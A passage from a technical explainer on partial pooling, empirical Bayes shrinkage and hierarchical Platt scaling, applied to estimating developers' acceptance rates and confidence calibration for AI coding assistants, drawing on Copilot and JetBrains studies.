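For developers far from the mean, the shrunken rate is much more accurate than the population mean, but it can be less accurate than their raw rate, as it was for Clemente. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods in economics, gives the exact condition. The raw rate is better than the shrunken rate for a developer more than √(2 + k/n) standard deviations of the true rates from the mean. After a few suggestions, almost nobody exceeds this limit. At n = k it is 1.73 standard deviations, which about 8% of developers exceed. The population mean would be the most accurate forecast for another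 44%, and the shrunken rate for the remaining 48%.

In the population with τ = 0.10, a developer who truly keeps 56% of suggestions is three standard deviations above the mean. After 20 suggestions, the typical error for this developer is 30 percentage points with the population mean, 15 with the shrunken rate and 11 with the raw rate. The raw rate is the most accurate here, but the engineer can't simply use it for people like this, because after 20 suggestions many of those who look extreme have just had an unusual run.

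### Limiting the pull on unusual developers

Efron and Morris first proposed their cap on shrinkage, known as limited translation, in 1971. The analyst can choose how strict to make the cap. For the baseball players, a cap of one standard error loses only about 10% of the reduction in error from shrinkage, according to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*.

With τ = 0.10 and 20 suggestions, one standard error is 9.5 points. A developer who has kept 12 of the 20 has a raw rate of 60% and a shrunken rate of 44%. The cap raises that estimate to just over 50%. The cap doesn't affect a developer who has kept 7 of the 20, because shrinkage lowers that rate by only about 4 points, from 35% to 31%. The cap applies only if the raw rate is more than 20 points from the population mean.

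For the developer whose true rate is 56%, the cap lowers the typical error at 20 suggestions from about 15 points to 14, but it raises the typical error over all developers from 6.9 points to 7.1. In the normal model, a cap of one standard error also keeps any developer's expected squared error to at most twice that of the raw rate.

When a log is very short, the cap can give a worse estimate than the population rate. After five suggestions, the standard error is 19 points. A developer who has kept three of the five has a raw rate of 60% and a shrunken rate of 33%, which the cap would raise to 41%. Averaged over all developers in the normal model, the typical error is 10.5 points for the capped estimate, 8.9 for ordinary shrinkage and 10.0 for the population mean. Efron and Morris designed the cap to protect people whose estimate would otherwise be their own average, but a new user of a coding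 assistant would otherwise get the population rate. Applying the cap only once the log has reached roughly k suggestions avoids most of the harm.

Statisticians are still looking for better ways to treat exceptional individuals. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) calls this "the Clemente problem" and describes the original solution as clever but ad hoc. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of true values from the data, then modifies the resulting rule to guard against errors in that estimate. One of its rules shrinks almost linearly near the centre and, like limited translation, limits shrinkage in the tails. For an acceptance rate, the simplest way to avoid shrinking an exceptional developer too far is to collect more data, since the weight on the developer's own record rises from about one half at 20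 suggestions to 85% at 100.

### When the mean and the variance come from the logs

In practice, an engineer has to estimate μ and τ² from other developers' logs. The basic method for estimating τ² subtracts the average noise variance, σ²/n, from the variance of the raw rates.

Hull and Kolesár show the size of this correction with estimates of how much elementary schools in one North Carolina district raise test scores. The raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121. After subtracting the noise, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.109. The shrunken estimates had a standard deviation of 0.097, so their spread isn't a good measure of real differences either.

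With short logs, leaving out the subtraction can make the shrunken rates less accurate than the population mean. Suppose τ is 0.05 and every developer has 20 suggestions. The raw rates will then have a standard deviation of about 11 points. An engineer who mistakes that for τ will calculate a k of 15 instead of the correct 76. The resulting rates have a typical error of 6.0 points, compared with 5.0 points for giving everybody the population mean.

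Partial pooling therefore helps from the first suggestion only if the value of k is reasonable. Repeating the earlier algebra with an arbitrary weight shows that the personal rate beats the population mean on average only if the weight on the developer's own record is less than twice the best weight. For very short logs, this means that the assumed k must be more than half the true one. If k is too large, the personal rate adjusts too slowly and misses some of the gain, but it still beats the population mean on average. An engineer who is unsure about k should therefore choose a high value.

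Another possible mistake is to assume that a developer's acceptance rate is unrelated to the length of their log. Hull and Kolesár call this assumption precision independence, and they warn that it fails if better schools attract more students and so have more precise estimates. Developers who dislike an assistant's suggestions might turn it off, leaving short logs full of dismissals. If developers with only five suggestions had a true average acceptance rate of 10%, shrinking their rates towards 26% with a k of 18 would produce an average estimate of about 23%. Adding more developers to the same model would not correct this error, because it would only estimate the wrong target more precisely. The remedy is to let the population mean, and if necessary the variance, depend on log length.

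If the model is right, estimating the prior costs little in a large group, even when μ is unknown as well as τ². Morris gives a formula that covers both, for normal data with equal noise. For N developers with n suggestions each, the expected squared error exceeds the ideal value by a proportion of

3k/(n·N)

One third of this excess comes from estimating the mean and two thirds from estimating the variance, as the results in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) confirm. With τ = 0.05 and 20 suggestions per developer, the excess is about 1.1% for 1,000 developers and 0.1% for 10,000. A developer needs at least two logged suggestions to help estimate τ², because one yes-or-no result cannot separate differences between people from noise. A single suggestion still helps to estimate μ.

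For ten developers the excess is 114%, so the squared error more than doubles. The typical error becomes 6.5 points, or about 6.1 if the engineer replaces negative weights with zero. Using the team's pooled rate for all ten would give a typical error of only 5.7 points. With so few people, the estimate of τ² is hardly usable. In this example, the subtraction gives a negative variance about 38% of the time, and *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes that the method cannot produce a weight when that happens. A ten-person team that wants personal rates would do better to take μ and τ² from a much larger group of similar developers and use its own logs only to update each person's rate.

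## How can a whole confidence map be partially pooled?

Unlike a personal acceptance rate, a personal map uses the confidence score, so it can separate a developer's stronger suggestions from the weaker ones. The hierarchical version of Platt scaling lets both the intercept and the slope vary between users:

logit p = (a + u) + (b + v)·s

As before, a and b define the population map. For each user, u raises or lowers all the probabilities, and v changes how strongly they depend on the score. The model assumes that these deviations come from a common normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviations τᵤ and τᵥ. A user with no data has u = v = 0 and gets the population map.

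Measuring s from its average helps because a + u is then the log-odds of keeping a suggestion with an average score. Otherwise the intercept is the log-odds for a suggestion with a score of zero, which the assistant may never make, and any error in the slope also causes error in the intercept.

### Fitting the maps

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a and b to everybody's data with an ordinary logistic regression.
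2. Estimate how much users' intercepts and slopes vary, and whether they vary together, by maximising the marginal likelihood.
3. For each user, find the u and v that best balance the fit to that user's log against the distance from zero.
4. Update u and v as new suggestions arrive, and re-estimate the population values from time to time, for instance when the code model changes.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed logs, averaged over the deviations users might have. It is low if τᵤ is too small, because the model then gives almost no probability to users with extreme records, and also if τᵤ is too large, because the model then predicts more extreme records than the logs contain. With yes-or-no outcomes this average has no exact formula, so software approximates it numerically. Most software re-estimates a and b along with τᵤ, because averaging many users' curves gives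 a slightly flatter curve than the typical user's. With τᵤ = 0.5, the slope from the ordinary regression is about 4% too low.

If intercepts and slopes vary independently, each user's estimate minimises

−(log-likelihood of the user's log) + u²/(2τᵤ²) + v²/(2τᵥ²)

The last two terms are the penalty that produces the shrinkage. When the log is short, the likelihood changes little as u moves, so the penalty keeps u close to zero. After hundreds of suggestions, the likelihood dominates. The penalty also gives a finite estimate for a new user who keeps all of the first five suggestions, for whom an ordinary logistic fit has no finite solution. Suppose those suggestions had average scores, the population map gives them a 26% chance of being kept, and τᵤ is 0.5. The penalised estimate is then u = 0.72, which raises that chance to 42%. The beta update for acceptance rates gives almost the same answer.

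The assistant can update the map after each suggestion without refitting it, by storing the current estimate and its precision (the inverse of its variance). Each suggestion adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the intercept and moves the intercept by (y − p) divided by the new precision, where p is the predicted probability of acceptance and y is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a dismissal. For a new user whose average suggestion starts at 26%, one acceptance raises the probability to 29.5%, and one dismissal lowers it to 24.8%. After 100 suggestions, an acceptance moves the intercept by only about 0.03. Updates to the slope work the same way, but also depend on how far the score is from average, so a suggestion with an average score gives no information about the slope.

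### Why the slope takes longer

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter. The variance of a separate estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. In logistic regression, if s is a suggestion's score minus the average score, that suggestion supplies p(1 − p) of information about the intercept and p(1 − p)·s² about the slope. The average of s² over many suggestions is the variance of the scores.

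The prior contributes information of 1/τ². The prior strength k is the number of suggestions that would contribute the same amount:

k for the intercept = 1/(τᵤ²·p(1 − p))

k for the slope = 1/(τᵥ²·p(1 − p)·Var(s))

For illustration, assume that the acceptance rate is 26%, so that p(1 − p) is 0.19, and that raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Assume also that the standard deviation across users is 0.5 for intercepts and 1 for slopes. Then k is about 21 for the intercept and 231 for the slope. The intercept's k is close to the 18 calculated earlier for acceptance rates with a τ of 0.10, because a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds is about 10 percentage points when the rate is 26%.

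| Suggestions from the user | Weight on the user's own intercept | Weight on the user's own slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 8% |
| 100 | 83% | 30% |
| 500 | 96% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 90% |

A separate personal map lacks this protection. After 100 suggestions, its slope has a standard error of about 1.5, which is larger than the assumed differences between users.

The gap between 21 and 231 depends on the assumed spreads. If we measure scores in standard deviations, each suggestion is equally informative about the intercept and the slope, but the assumed spread across users is only 0.15 for slopes, compared with 0.5 for intercepts. The slope takes longer to learn because the assumed differences in slope have less effect on the probabilities. If users' slopes had a standard deviation of 3.3 on the original scale, both values of k would be 21.

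Because the slope has a smaller effect, personalising it also improves predictions less. Under these assumptions, knowing every user's intercept perfectly would lower the average Brier score by about 0.009, and knowing every slope would lower it by a further 0.0008. An engineer could therefore personalise only the intercept and lose very little. The full model already does nearly this, since it keeps v close to zero until a user has hundreds of suggestions.

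### Three ways to choose the amount of pooling

The simplest method is to write the penalty by hand. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, does this to calibrate an AI forecasting system whose questions come from nine sources, such as prediction markets and economic databases. All sources share one slope, but each has its own intercept, with a penalty of λ times its squared deviation. Murphy sets λ to 1 without formal tuning and reports that the results change little within a factor of ten. Since λ corresponds to 1/(2τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the sources' intercepts, setting λ to 1 amounts to assuming that τ is 0.71.

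Empirical Bayes estimates τ from the data by marginal likelihood, as in the four steps above. Once τ is estimated, each user's map is calculated in the same way as with a hand-written penalty. Another option is cross-validation, which means trying several penalties and keeping the one that best predicts held-out outcomes. Murphy uses cross-validation in another part of the system, which shrinks the average of repeated forecasts towards a prior, and describes it as simpler and more robust than maximising the marginal likelihood.

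Full Bayesian sampling also treats the population values as uncertain. It produces many plausible sets of values for a, b, the spreads and every user's deviations, instead of one best set. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) reports that drawing 800 sets for two groups, with 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer. That is too slow to repeat after every suggestion, but a company could sample the population values overnight and use the quick update for individual users during the day.

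| Method | What sets the amount of pooling | Work required | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised estimate | The analyst or cross-validation | A small optimisation for each user | One map per user |
| Empirical Bayes | The spread among users, through the marginal likelihood | An occasional fit across users, then the same small optimisation | One map per user, with approximate uncertainty that treats τ as known |
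| Full Bayesian sampling | The spread among users, combined with a prior on τ | Hundreds or thousands of draws | A range of plausible maps per user, including uncertainty about τ |

The range of maps affects the forecasts. If the typical developer keeps 26% of average suggestions and τᵤ is 0.5, new users as a group keep about 27%, because the logistic curve is not straight. Averaging over the draws gives the 27%, while setting u = 0 in the formula gives 26%. The difference disappears as the user's log grows.

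Bayesian intervals are reliable only if the model is roughly right. In one set of tests by Ji and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 99.9% of the time with 10 labels and 92.3% with 100. The researchers attribute the overconfidence with more labels to curves that don't fit the data exactly.

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, use the same draws to give a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. To test whether a developer will dismiss a new suggestion, their method adds it to the developer's log as a dismissal and calculates the model's probability for each outcome in the log. If the new outcome ranks in the least probable 10%, the method rules out a dismissal. It then repeats the test for an acceptance. The remaining outcomes include the real one at least 90% of the time for each developer, if the developer's suggestions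 are exchangeable. With fewer than nine logged suggestions, no new outcome can rank in the bottom 10%, so the method rules nothing out. The guarantee applies only to the set of remaining outcomes, so a stated probability, such as 30%, may still be wrong.

### A penalised method on ordinary prediction tasks

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, tested penalised maps on groups that an algorithm found in the data. Their method fits a global map, divides the cases into clusters (four by default), and fits a map to each cluster with a penalty of λ times the squared distance between its parameters and the global ones. Each case belongs partly to every cluster, so its final probability is a weighted mixture of the cluster maps' outputs.

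On six tabular datasets, mostly medical, global Platt scaling reduced the average log loss from 0.376 to 0.300. (Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome.) The clustered maps reduced it by only another 0.5%, to 0.298, and the Brier score hardly changed. The best clustered method had a lower log loss than the best global one in all 36 comparisons. But five of the six datasets had more than 250 calibration cases per cluster on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about users with short logs.

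Lavi and colleagues also show that a constant forecast can have a lower ECE than shrunken group forecasts. If two groups of equal size have true rates of 70% and 30%, replacing a 50% forecast for everyone with forecasts of 60% and 40% raises the ECE from zero to 0.10 but improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22. The ECE rises because these forecasts are shrunk too far for groups whose rates are already known. With the right amount of shrinkage, developers who get a forecast of 60% keep about 60% on average, so the ECE across all users is close to zero. The population map can also have an ECE close to zero, so comparing it with the partially pooled map requires the Brier score or log loss.

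### Continued training is an implicit form of shrinkage

Another way to personalise a map is to start from the population values and keep training on the user's data, as Koohestani and colleagues do for JetBrains users. If the training takes only a few small steps, the map stays near its starting point, much as it would with a penalty. But the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it moves, and neither depends on how much users really differ.

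Suppose the assistant takes one training step per suggestion at a fixed learning rate. With the illustrative values above, a rate of 0.17 moves the intercept halfway to the user's own value after 21 suggestions, which matches the best weight at that point. But the intercept then moves too far, reaching 96% of the way after 100 suggestions, when the best weight is 83%. The slope moves too slowly, reaching 16% of the way after 231 suggestions, when it should have moved half.

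With a fixed learning rate, the intercept also stays about as noisy as a separate estimate from the latest 60 suggestions, however long the log becomes. Old suggestions gradually lose their influence, which could be useful if developers' habits change, but an engineer should choose that rate deliberately.

Retraining on the whole log can also go wrong if the training program minimises the average loss and always takes the same number of steps. The map for a user with five suggestions then moves as far towards that user's best fit as the map for a user with 500. Training on the total loss avoids this, because longer logs then produce larger steps. An explicit penalty is easier to check, because it corresponds directly to an assumption about how much users differ.

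### Teams, languages and projects

Users belong to groups, and a model can pool at several levels at once. For example, the intercept could be the sum of a population value and deviations for the team, the programming language and the user. Each set of deviations has its own variance and shrinks towards zero. A new developer then starts from the map for their team and language instead of the map for everybody.

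Group information improves the starting estimate for a new user but makes the user's own data less valuable. In the illustration, users' intercepts have a variance of 0.25. If 0.10 of that comes from differences between teams, and the model estimates the team's average well, the remaining variance is 0.15. The expected squared error for a new user falls by 40%, and k rises from 21 to 35, because users vary less around their team's average than around the overall average.

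Unlike a personal intercept, separate deviations for each language can also change which suggestions rank highest for a developer who writes in more than one language, such as Python and SQL.

Murphy's separate intercepts for question sources are an example of an intermediate level. In early tests on the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index, which is 100·(1 − √Brier score), by 0.72 points, and the hierarchical version raised it by 0.98. When the system couldn't see the crowd's forecasts, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80 points. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration produced no statistically clear gain overall.

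Each extra level needs enough groups to estimate its variance. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), a study of an AI hiring platform, covers only three firms and fits a separate Platt map to each. The maps reduced the average gap between predicted and observed 90-day retention from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at another and from 6.3 to 3.8 at the third. The study does not compare them with a pooled version, and with only three firms, an engineer would have to choose the penalty for one mostly by judgement.

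### Groups of questions instead of users

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) tested the full model, with a separate intercept and slope for each group of similar question-answer pairs. Two language models, Mistral and Gemma, answered questions from five benchmarks and stated their confidence as a number or a phrase. Llama 3.1 judged whether each answer matched the reference. To form the groups, the researchers used a small language model to represent each pair as a list of numbers, and an algorithm grouped pairs with similar numbers.

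The hierarchical version fits the regression to half of the calibration data. In the other half, it replaces the true labels with the fitted probabilities and averages these within each group and confidence bin. The pooled version does the same with a single regression for all groups. The unscaled version skips the regression and averages the true labels, so groups share no information.

This table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups and bins. Each figure is the mean of four results, from two models and two ways of asking for confidence:

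| Benchmark | Unscaled | Pooled | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.199 | 0.166 | 0.161 |
| SciQ | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| TriviaQA | 0.255 | 0.182 | 0.192 |

Both regression-based versions had lower errors than the unscaled one in 11 of these 12 comparisons. It is much less clear which of the two is better. On MMLU, the hierarchical version had the lower error in three comparisons and was 0.001 higher in the fourth. It also did well on BigBench, where its largest lead was an error of 0.142 against 0.193 for the pooled version. On SciQ and TriviaQA, the pooled version had the lower error in all eight comparisons, although the reported intervals overlap in six of them.

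The pooled version gives every group essentially the same curve, so the hierarchical version has to beat it to show that group-specific maps help. It does so on some benchmarks and not on others, as one would expect if groups differ more in some datasets. Plain Platt scaling also uses one curve for everybody, but its average error on MMLU was 0.234, compared with 0.166 for the pooled version. Adapting to groups can't explain that difference, so it must come from the binning or from how the error measure treats binned forecasts.

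### Why the guarantee needs 300 examples per bin

Manggala and colleagues also prove a guarantee that makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. With probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin of every group is at most

ε = √( ln(2N/(bα)) / (2(b − 1)) ) + ν

where N is the total number of examples, b is the minimum number in each bin, and ν allows for errors in the labels. For an error of 0.1 with 1,000 examples and correct labels, they recommend about 300 examples per bin. This is far more than the k of 21 for a personal intercept, or the 25 examples that give a rate near 50% a standard error of 0.1.

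Most of the increase comes from requiring more certainty. Keeping the error in one bin below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 96 examples under the usual normal approximation. A bound that holds for any distribution raises this to about 185. Requiring all the bins to meet the limit at once raises it to about 250, and reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 2% brings it close to 300. The guarantee must cover more bins as the dataset grows, so the recommended number rises to about 500 per bin with 20,000 examples. With 500 examples per bin, a developer with five bins would need 2,500 suggestions.

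Partial pooling does not reduce these numbers, because the proof treats each bin separately and does not use similarities between groups. Pooling can even weaken the guarantee. When fitted probabilities replace true labels, any misfit in the regression enters through ν, and a larger bin can't remove it. The guarantee covers the worst case, whereas k shows when a user's own data start to matter on average. A team that only wants better average forecasts need not wait for 300 examples per bin.

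### Pooling prevents occasional large errors

Ji and colleagues compared hierarchical maps with separate Bayesian maps at several sample sizes. They wanted to measure how much a classifier's accuracy differs between two demographic groups when only a few cases have labels. They fitted a calibration map to each group's labelled cases and used it to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled ones. The maps use beta calibration, which is related to Platt scaling but more flexible, with separate slopes for ln s and ln(1 − s).

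In most of their tests, the two kinds of map were about equally accurate. For a neural network's predictions of income, separate maps gave slightly better estimates of the difference between racial groups at every sample size. But the separate maps sometimes failed badly. The worst case was a simple classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, predicting rearrest for violent crime. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated difference between men and women:

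| Labelled cases | Labelled cases only, no map | Separate maps | Hierarchical maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 12.4 | 30.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With 20 to 100 labels, the separate maps were worse than using no map. The hierarchical maps avoided this, and by 1,000 labels the two kinds of map were equally accurate.

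Two groups provide little information about how much groups vary, so the priors that Ji and colleagues chose must have determined much of the pooling. They therefore repeated one analysis, using the income data, with priors from a tenth to ten times the original width. Narrower priors keep the two groups' maps closer to each other and to the original scores. With 10 labels, the neural network's error was 2.6 points under the narrowest priors and 10.4 under the widest. With 1,000 labels, it stayed between 1.4 and 2.3 points at every width. So when data are scarce, pooling too little can increase error much more than pooling too much, which agrees with the earlier advice to choose a high k when its value is uncertain.

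## How much do developers differ from one another?

How much data each developer must supply depends mainly on τ, the standard deviation of developers' true rates. The earlier examples assumed values of 3, 5 and 10 percentage points, which gave values of k from 18 to 213. A company can measure τ from its own logs. Anyone without logs has to rely on published studies, which give only rough limits on τ.

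### Removing the noise from the observed spread

An engineer estimates τ² by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the raw rates, as before. Statisticians call this the method of moments. For a developer who kept a fraction x of n suggestions, x(1 − x)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance.

Suppose 1,000 developers have 50 suggestions each. They keep 26% on average, and their raw rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, which is a variance of 0.0144. The average noise variance is 0.0036. The difference is 0.0108, so τ is about 0.10 and k is about 17. The result is very sensitive to the observed spread:

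| Observed standard deviation | Estimated τ | k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 13.8 points | 9 |
| 12 points | 10.4 points | 17 |
| 9 points | 6.6 points | 43 |
| 7 points | 3.3 points | 178 |
| 6.2 points | 0 | infinite |

With 1,000 developers and an observed spread of 12 points, sampling error leaves k between about 15 and 19. With only 20 developers and the same observed spread, k could be anything from about 9 to more than 100.

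The last row of the table shows the spread that chance alone would produce if every developer had the same true rate. If the observed spread is this small or smaller, the estimate of τ² is zero or negative, and engineers usually set it to zero. Every developer then gets the population rate, however long their log becomes. This is sensible for a large group, because an estimate of zero from 1,000 developers means the true spread is probably below 2 points, so k is at least several hundred. But with only ten developers, the estimate could be zero even when the true spread is 8 points and k is below 30.

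The subtraction also assumes that suggestions are independent. If a developer's acceptances come in runs, the formula underestimates the noise and therefore overestimates τ. One check is to calculate each developer's rate in two separate periods, such as odd and even weeks. If the noise in one period is unrelated to the noise in the other, the covariance between the two sets of rates estimates τ² without any subtraction. In the example above, rates from two batches of 25 suggestions should have a correlation of about 0.60.

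### A filter for GitHub Copilot

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied how well a model can predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. They used two weeks of logs from 535 people at Microsoft who wrote Python with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, so the results are for a much weaker assistant than today's. The logs contain 168,807 suggestions, about 316 per programmer, and the programmers accepted roughly a fifth of them.

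The aim was to hide suggestions that the programmer would probably reject. Every suggestion costs the programmer some time to check, and sometimes to wait for. An accepted suggestion saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. Showing it is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of acceptance is above

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

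For example, if checking takes 4 seconds, writing takes 25, editing takes 5 and there is no wait, the threshold is 4/(25 − 5), or 20%. The threshold can differ between people, because a fast typist saves less time by accepting a suggestion.

The researchers could not calculate this threshold for each suggestion because their best model explained only 13% of the variance in checking time. They instead chose fixed cut-offs so that nearly all hidden suggestions were ones programmers would have rejected. In the filter's first stage, a model uses the code and the recent session to make a prediction before Copilot generates anything. If that prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model determines whether to show it.

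On held-out logs, the filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It would also have avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. The other 8.7% were about a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers accepted. The researchers calculate that this setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect that to be an overestimate. Subtracting the lost acceptances gives about 38%. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot.

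### What the programmer's identity added

Mozannar and colleagues measured their models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion has a higher predicted chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For programmers absent from the training data, the second model had an AUC of 0.780 and an ECE of 0.10. When they added the programmer's identity as an input and tested the model on new sessions from programmers in the training data, the AUC rose to 0.795.

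The extra 0.015 does not isolate the value of knowing who the programmer is, because the comparison changes two things at once. The second test adds the programmer's identity, but it also lets the model train on other sessions from the same people, who may have been working on the same code. That training could help even without the identity input, so the gain may overstate the value of identity. It may also understate it, because the first model's inputs already included the programmer's last five actions, which reveal something about that person's acceptance rate. The people in the two tests also differ, and the first test covered only about 107 people. A cleaner experiment would keep the same sessions and remove only the identity input.

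Even a clean gain in AUC would not show that personalisation helps to rank any one developer's suggestions. If Ben accepts more suggestions than Ana, a model can raise their combined AUC by ranking his suggestions above hers, without changing the order within either person's suggestions.

The researchers also tested how much data a model for one programmer might need. The AUC was 0.69 with 1,688 training examples and 0.75 with a quarter of the full training set. The average programmer in the study would take about 11 weeks to accumulate 1,688 suggestions. Because the training examples came from many programmers, the test gives only a rough idea of how a model trained on one person's data would perform.

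### Looking for a published spread

The Copilot logs contain about 316 suggestions per programmer, enough for a good estimate of τ, but the paper does not report how acceptance rates varied across the 535 people. The JetBrains logs that Koohestani and colleagues analysed could give an even better estimate, because they contain more than 24 million records from over 750,000 devices. A limited search found no published distribution of acceptance or retention rates across developers precise enough to calculate k, although one may exist.

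The closest evidence is a survey by Kilo, a company that makes a coding assistant, on how often its users accept autocomplete suggestions. Of the 127 answers, 20 were "almost always" (over 80%), 52 "often", 46 "sometimes" and 9 "rarely". Kilo takes "often" and "sometimes" together to mean roughly 20% to 80%. Depending on where that range is split, the answers imply a τ of about 19 to 23 points and a k of only 4 to 6. But people are probably poor judges of their own acceptance rates, and their mistakes add to the spread. The implied average of about 54% is also far above the rates in the logs discussed here.

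The Copilot study allows an indirect calculation. If a forecast uses only each developer's true acceptance rate, its AUC is

1/2 + D/(4μ(1 − μ))

where D is the average difference between the rates of two randomly chosen developers. If the rates are normally distributed, D is about 1.13·τ. When Mozannar and colleagues removed all information about the suggestion from their personalised model, its AUC fell to 0.631. The model still had the programmer's identity, recent actions and surrounding code. With an average acceptance rate of 21%, differences between programmers would produce that AUC on their own if τ were about 8 points. Some of the model's accuracy presumably came from the code and the recent actions, so τ is probably smaller than that and k is probably at least 25. This limit could be wrong if the model made poor use of the identity input, or if a few programmers had extreme rates.

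Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, report results that point the other way. They trained a small neural network on six months of logs from 113 developers in 12 projects at a large technology company. Its 12 inputs describe the recent history of the developer and the project, and the version of the editing software, but not the individual suggestion. The network predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly on the latest fifth of the logs, compared with about 90% for always predicting rejection. Developers accepted 86% of the suggestions that the network predicted they would accept, and only 1.4% of the others. If these two sets of suggestions had gone to two separate groups of developers, k would be below one.

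However, the network's two groups mix people, projects, weeks and software versions, so they do not measure how much developers differ. The result is also hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.631 from the Copilot logs. Acceptances at this company may have been concentrated among a few enthusiastic users or in a few good software releases. The accuracy would also be inflated if a developer's recorded history overlapped with the suggestions being tested. Until someone publishes the spread between developers, the Copilot limit is the more cautious basis for choosing k, because a high k does less harm than a low one.

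### Different people or different work?

Even a precise estimate of τ does not explain why developers' rates differ. Ana may be more demanding than Ben, or she may do work for which the assistant is less useful. A personal map can correct for either, as long as her work stays the same. But if the work is the cause, her map will be wrong as soon as she changes projects. It would be better to give the model information about the work, because it can learn the effect of each kind of work from everyone who does it.

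*Reading Between the Lines* (2024), an earlier study of 21 programmers by the same group, found that acceptance rates differed by about 17 percentage points between data-manipulation tasks and tasks involving classes and boilerplate code. With so few participants, some of that gap may reflect who did which task. Assuming the gap is entirely due to the tasks and developers have identical preferences, the standard deviation of developers' acceptance rates would be 8.6 points if half of them did only one type of task and half did only the other. It would be 4.9 points if each developer's mix of the two were random, with every proportion equally likely. Differences in work alone could therefore produce as large a spread as the Copilot results allow.

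Programming language seems to matter less. In *Beyond Acceptance Rates*, Schrijver analysed logs from 26,000 users of JetBrains editors. Users of JetBrains AI Assistant accepted roughly 10% of suggestions in Python, 13% in TypeScript and 15% in Java. If equal numbers of developers used each language and nothing else differed, τ would be only about 2 points. The tool made a bigger difference. In Python, a JetBrains tool that completes only single lines had almost twice AI Assistant's acceptance rate.

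Jiang and colleagues come closest to comparing people with projects. Leaving out the developer's past acceptance rate lowered the network's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, while leaving out the project's lowered it by only 1.2. This suggests that the person matters more, but the test understates the project's importance. A developer's past rate also reflects the project they work on, so it can partly replace the project's rate when that is left out. The project's rate is a poorer substitute for the developer's because it averages over about nine people.

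The most important input was the version of the editing software. Performance fell by 7.4 points when the researchers left it out. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions, which the company attributes to the model's training data having fallen behind changes in the software and its libraries. A developer who had not updated could therefore seem easier to please.

What an assistant shows also affects acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion, then used it to choose how much of a correct solution to display for 164 Python problems. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the fragment with the highest predicted acceptance was within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was just the first token. A programmer is more likely to accept one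 correct line than a long block that might contain a mistake, so ranking by acceptance can favour short, less useful fragments. However, the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short. Schrijver found no consistent trend with length. If anything, acceptance was higher for longer suggestions, but the samples of long ones were small. If an assistant shows two developers suggestions of different lengths, their acceptance rates could differ even if their standards are the same.

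### Clusters of similar code

The type of work can change the whole calibration map as well as the acceptance rate. Lin and colleagues' cluster maps helped more with code refinement (revising code in response to reviewers' comments) than with program repair. With the same confidence score and measure of success as in their ECE results above, the cluster maps had a better Brier score than the global map for 11 of the 14 models on refinement, by 0.01 to 0.05. On repair, they improved the score for only three models, by 0.01 or 0.02. The gains in ECE were also smaller for repair, at most 0.05 compared with 0.16 for refinement.

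Lin and colleagues attribute this to how varied the tasks are. A reviewer can ask for almost anything, while the repair problems all come from a fixed set of automated code checks. How much the clusters differed mattered more than how many there were. The best settings used 3 to 13 clusters for repair but only 3 to 7 for refinement, where the gains were larger.

Some of the improvement in refinement comes from avoiding a global map that didn't suit the new data, rather than from differences between clusters. That map did poorly there, with an ECE usually above 0.14, partly because the test problems differed from the training ones. For problems that belonged to no cluster, the best settings usually used the model's uncorrected confidence instead of the global map.

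### The same person at different moments

A developer's response to a suggestion also depends on what they are doing. The 21 programmers in the earlier study went back over their sessions and labelled each moment with one of 12 activities, such as thinking about new code or looking at documentation. Mozannar and colleagues used 1,096 of the suggestions to predict acceptance, each time testing on a programmer left out of training. Adding the activity labels raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. The participants could see what they had done when they chose the labels, so some labels may reflect whether they accepted the suggestion. Still, the large improvement suggests that much of the apparent noise in a log has a cause that the log does not record.

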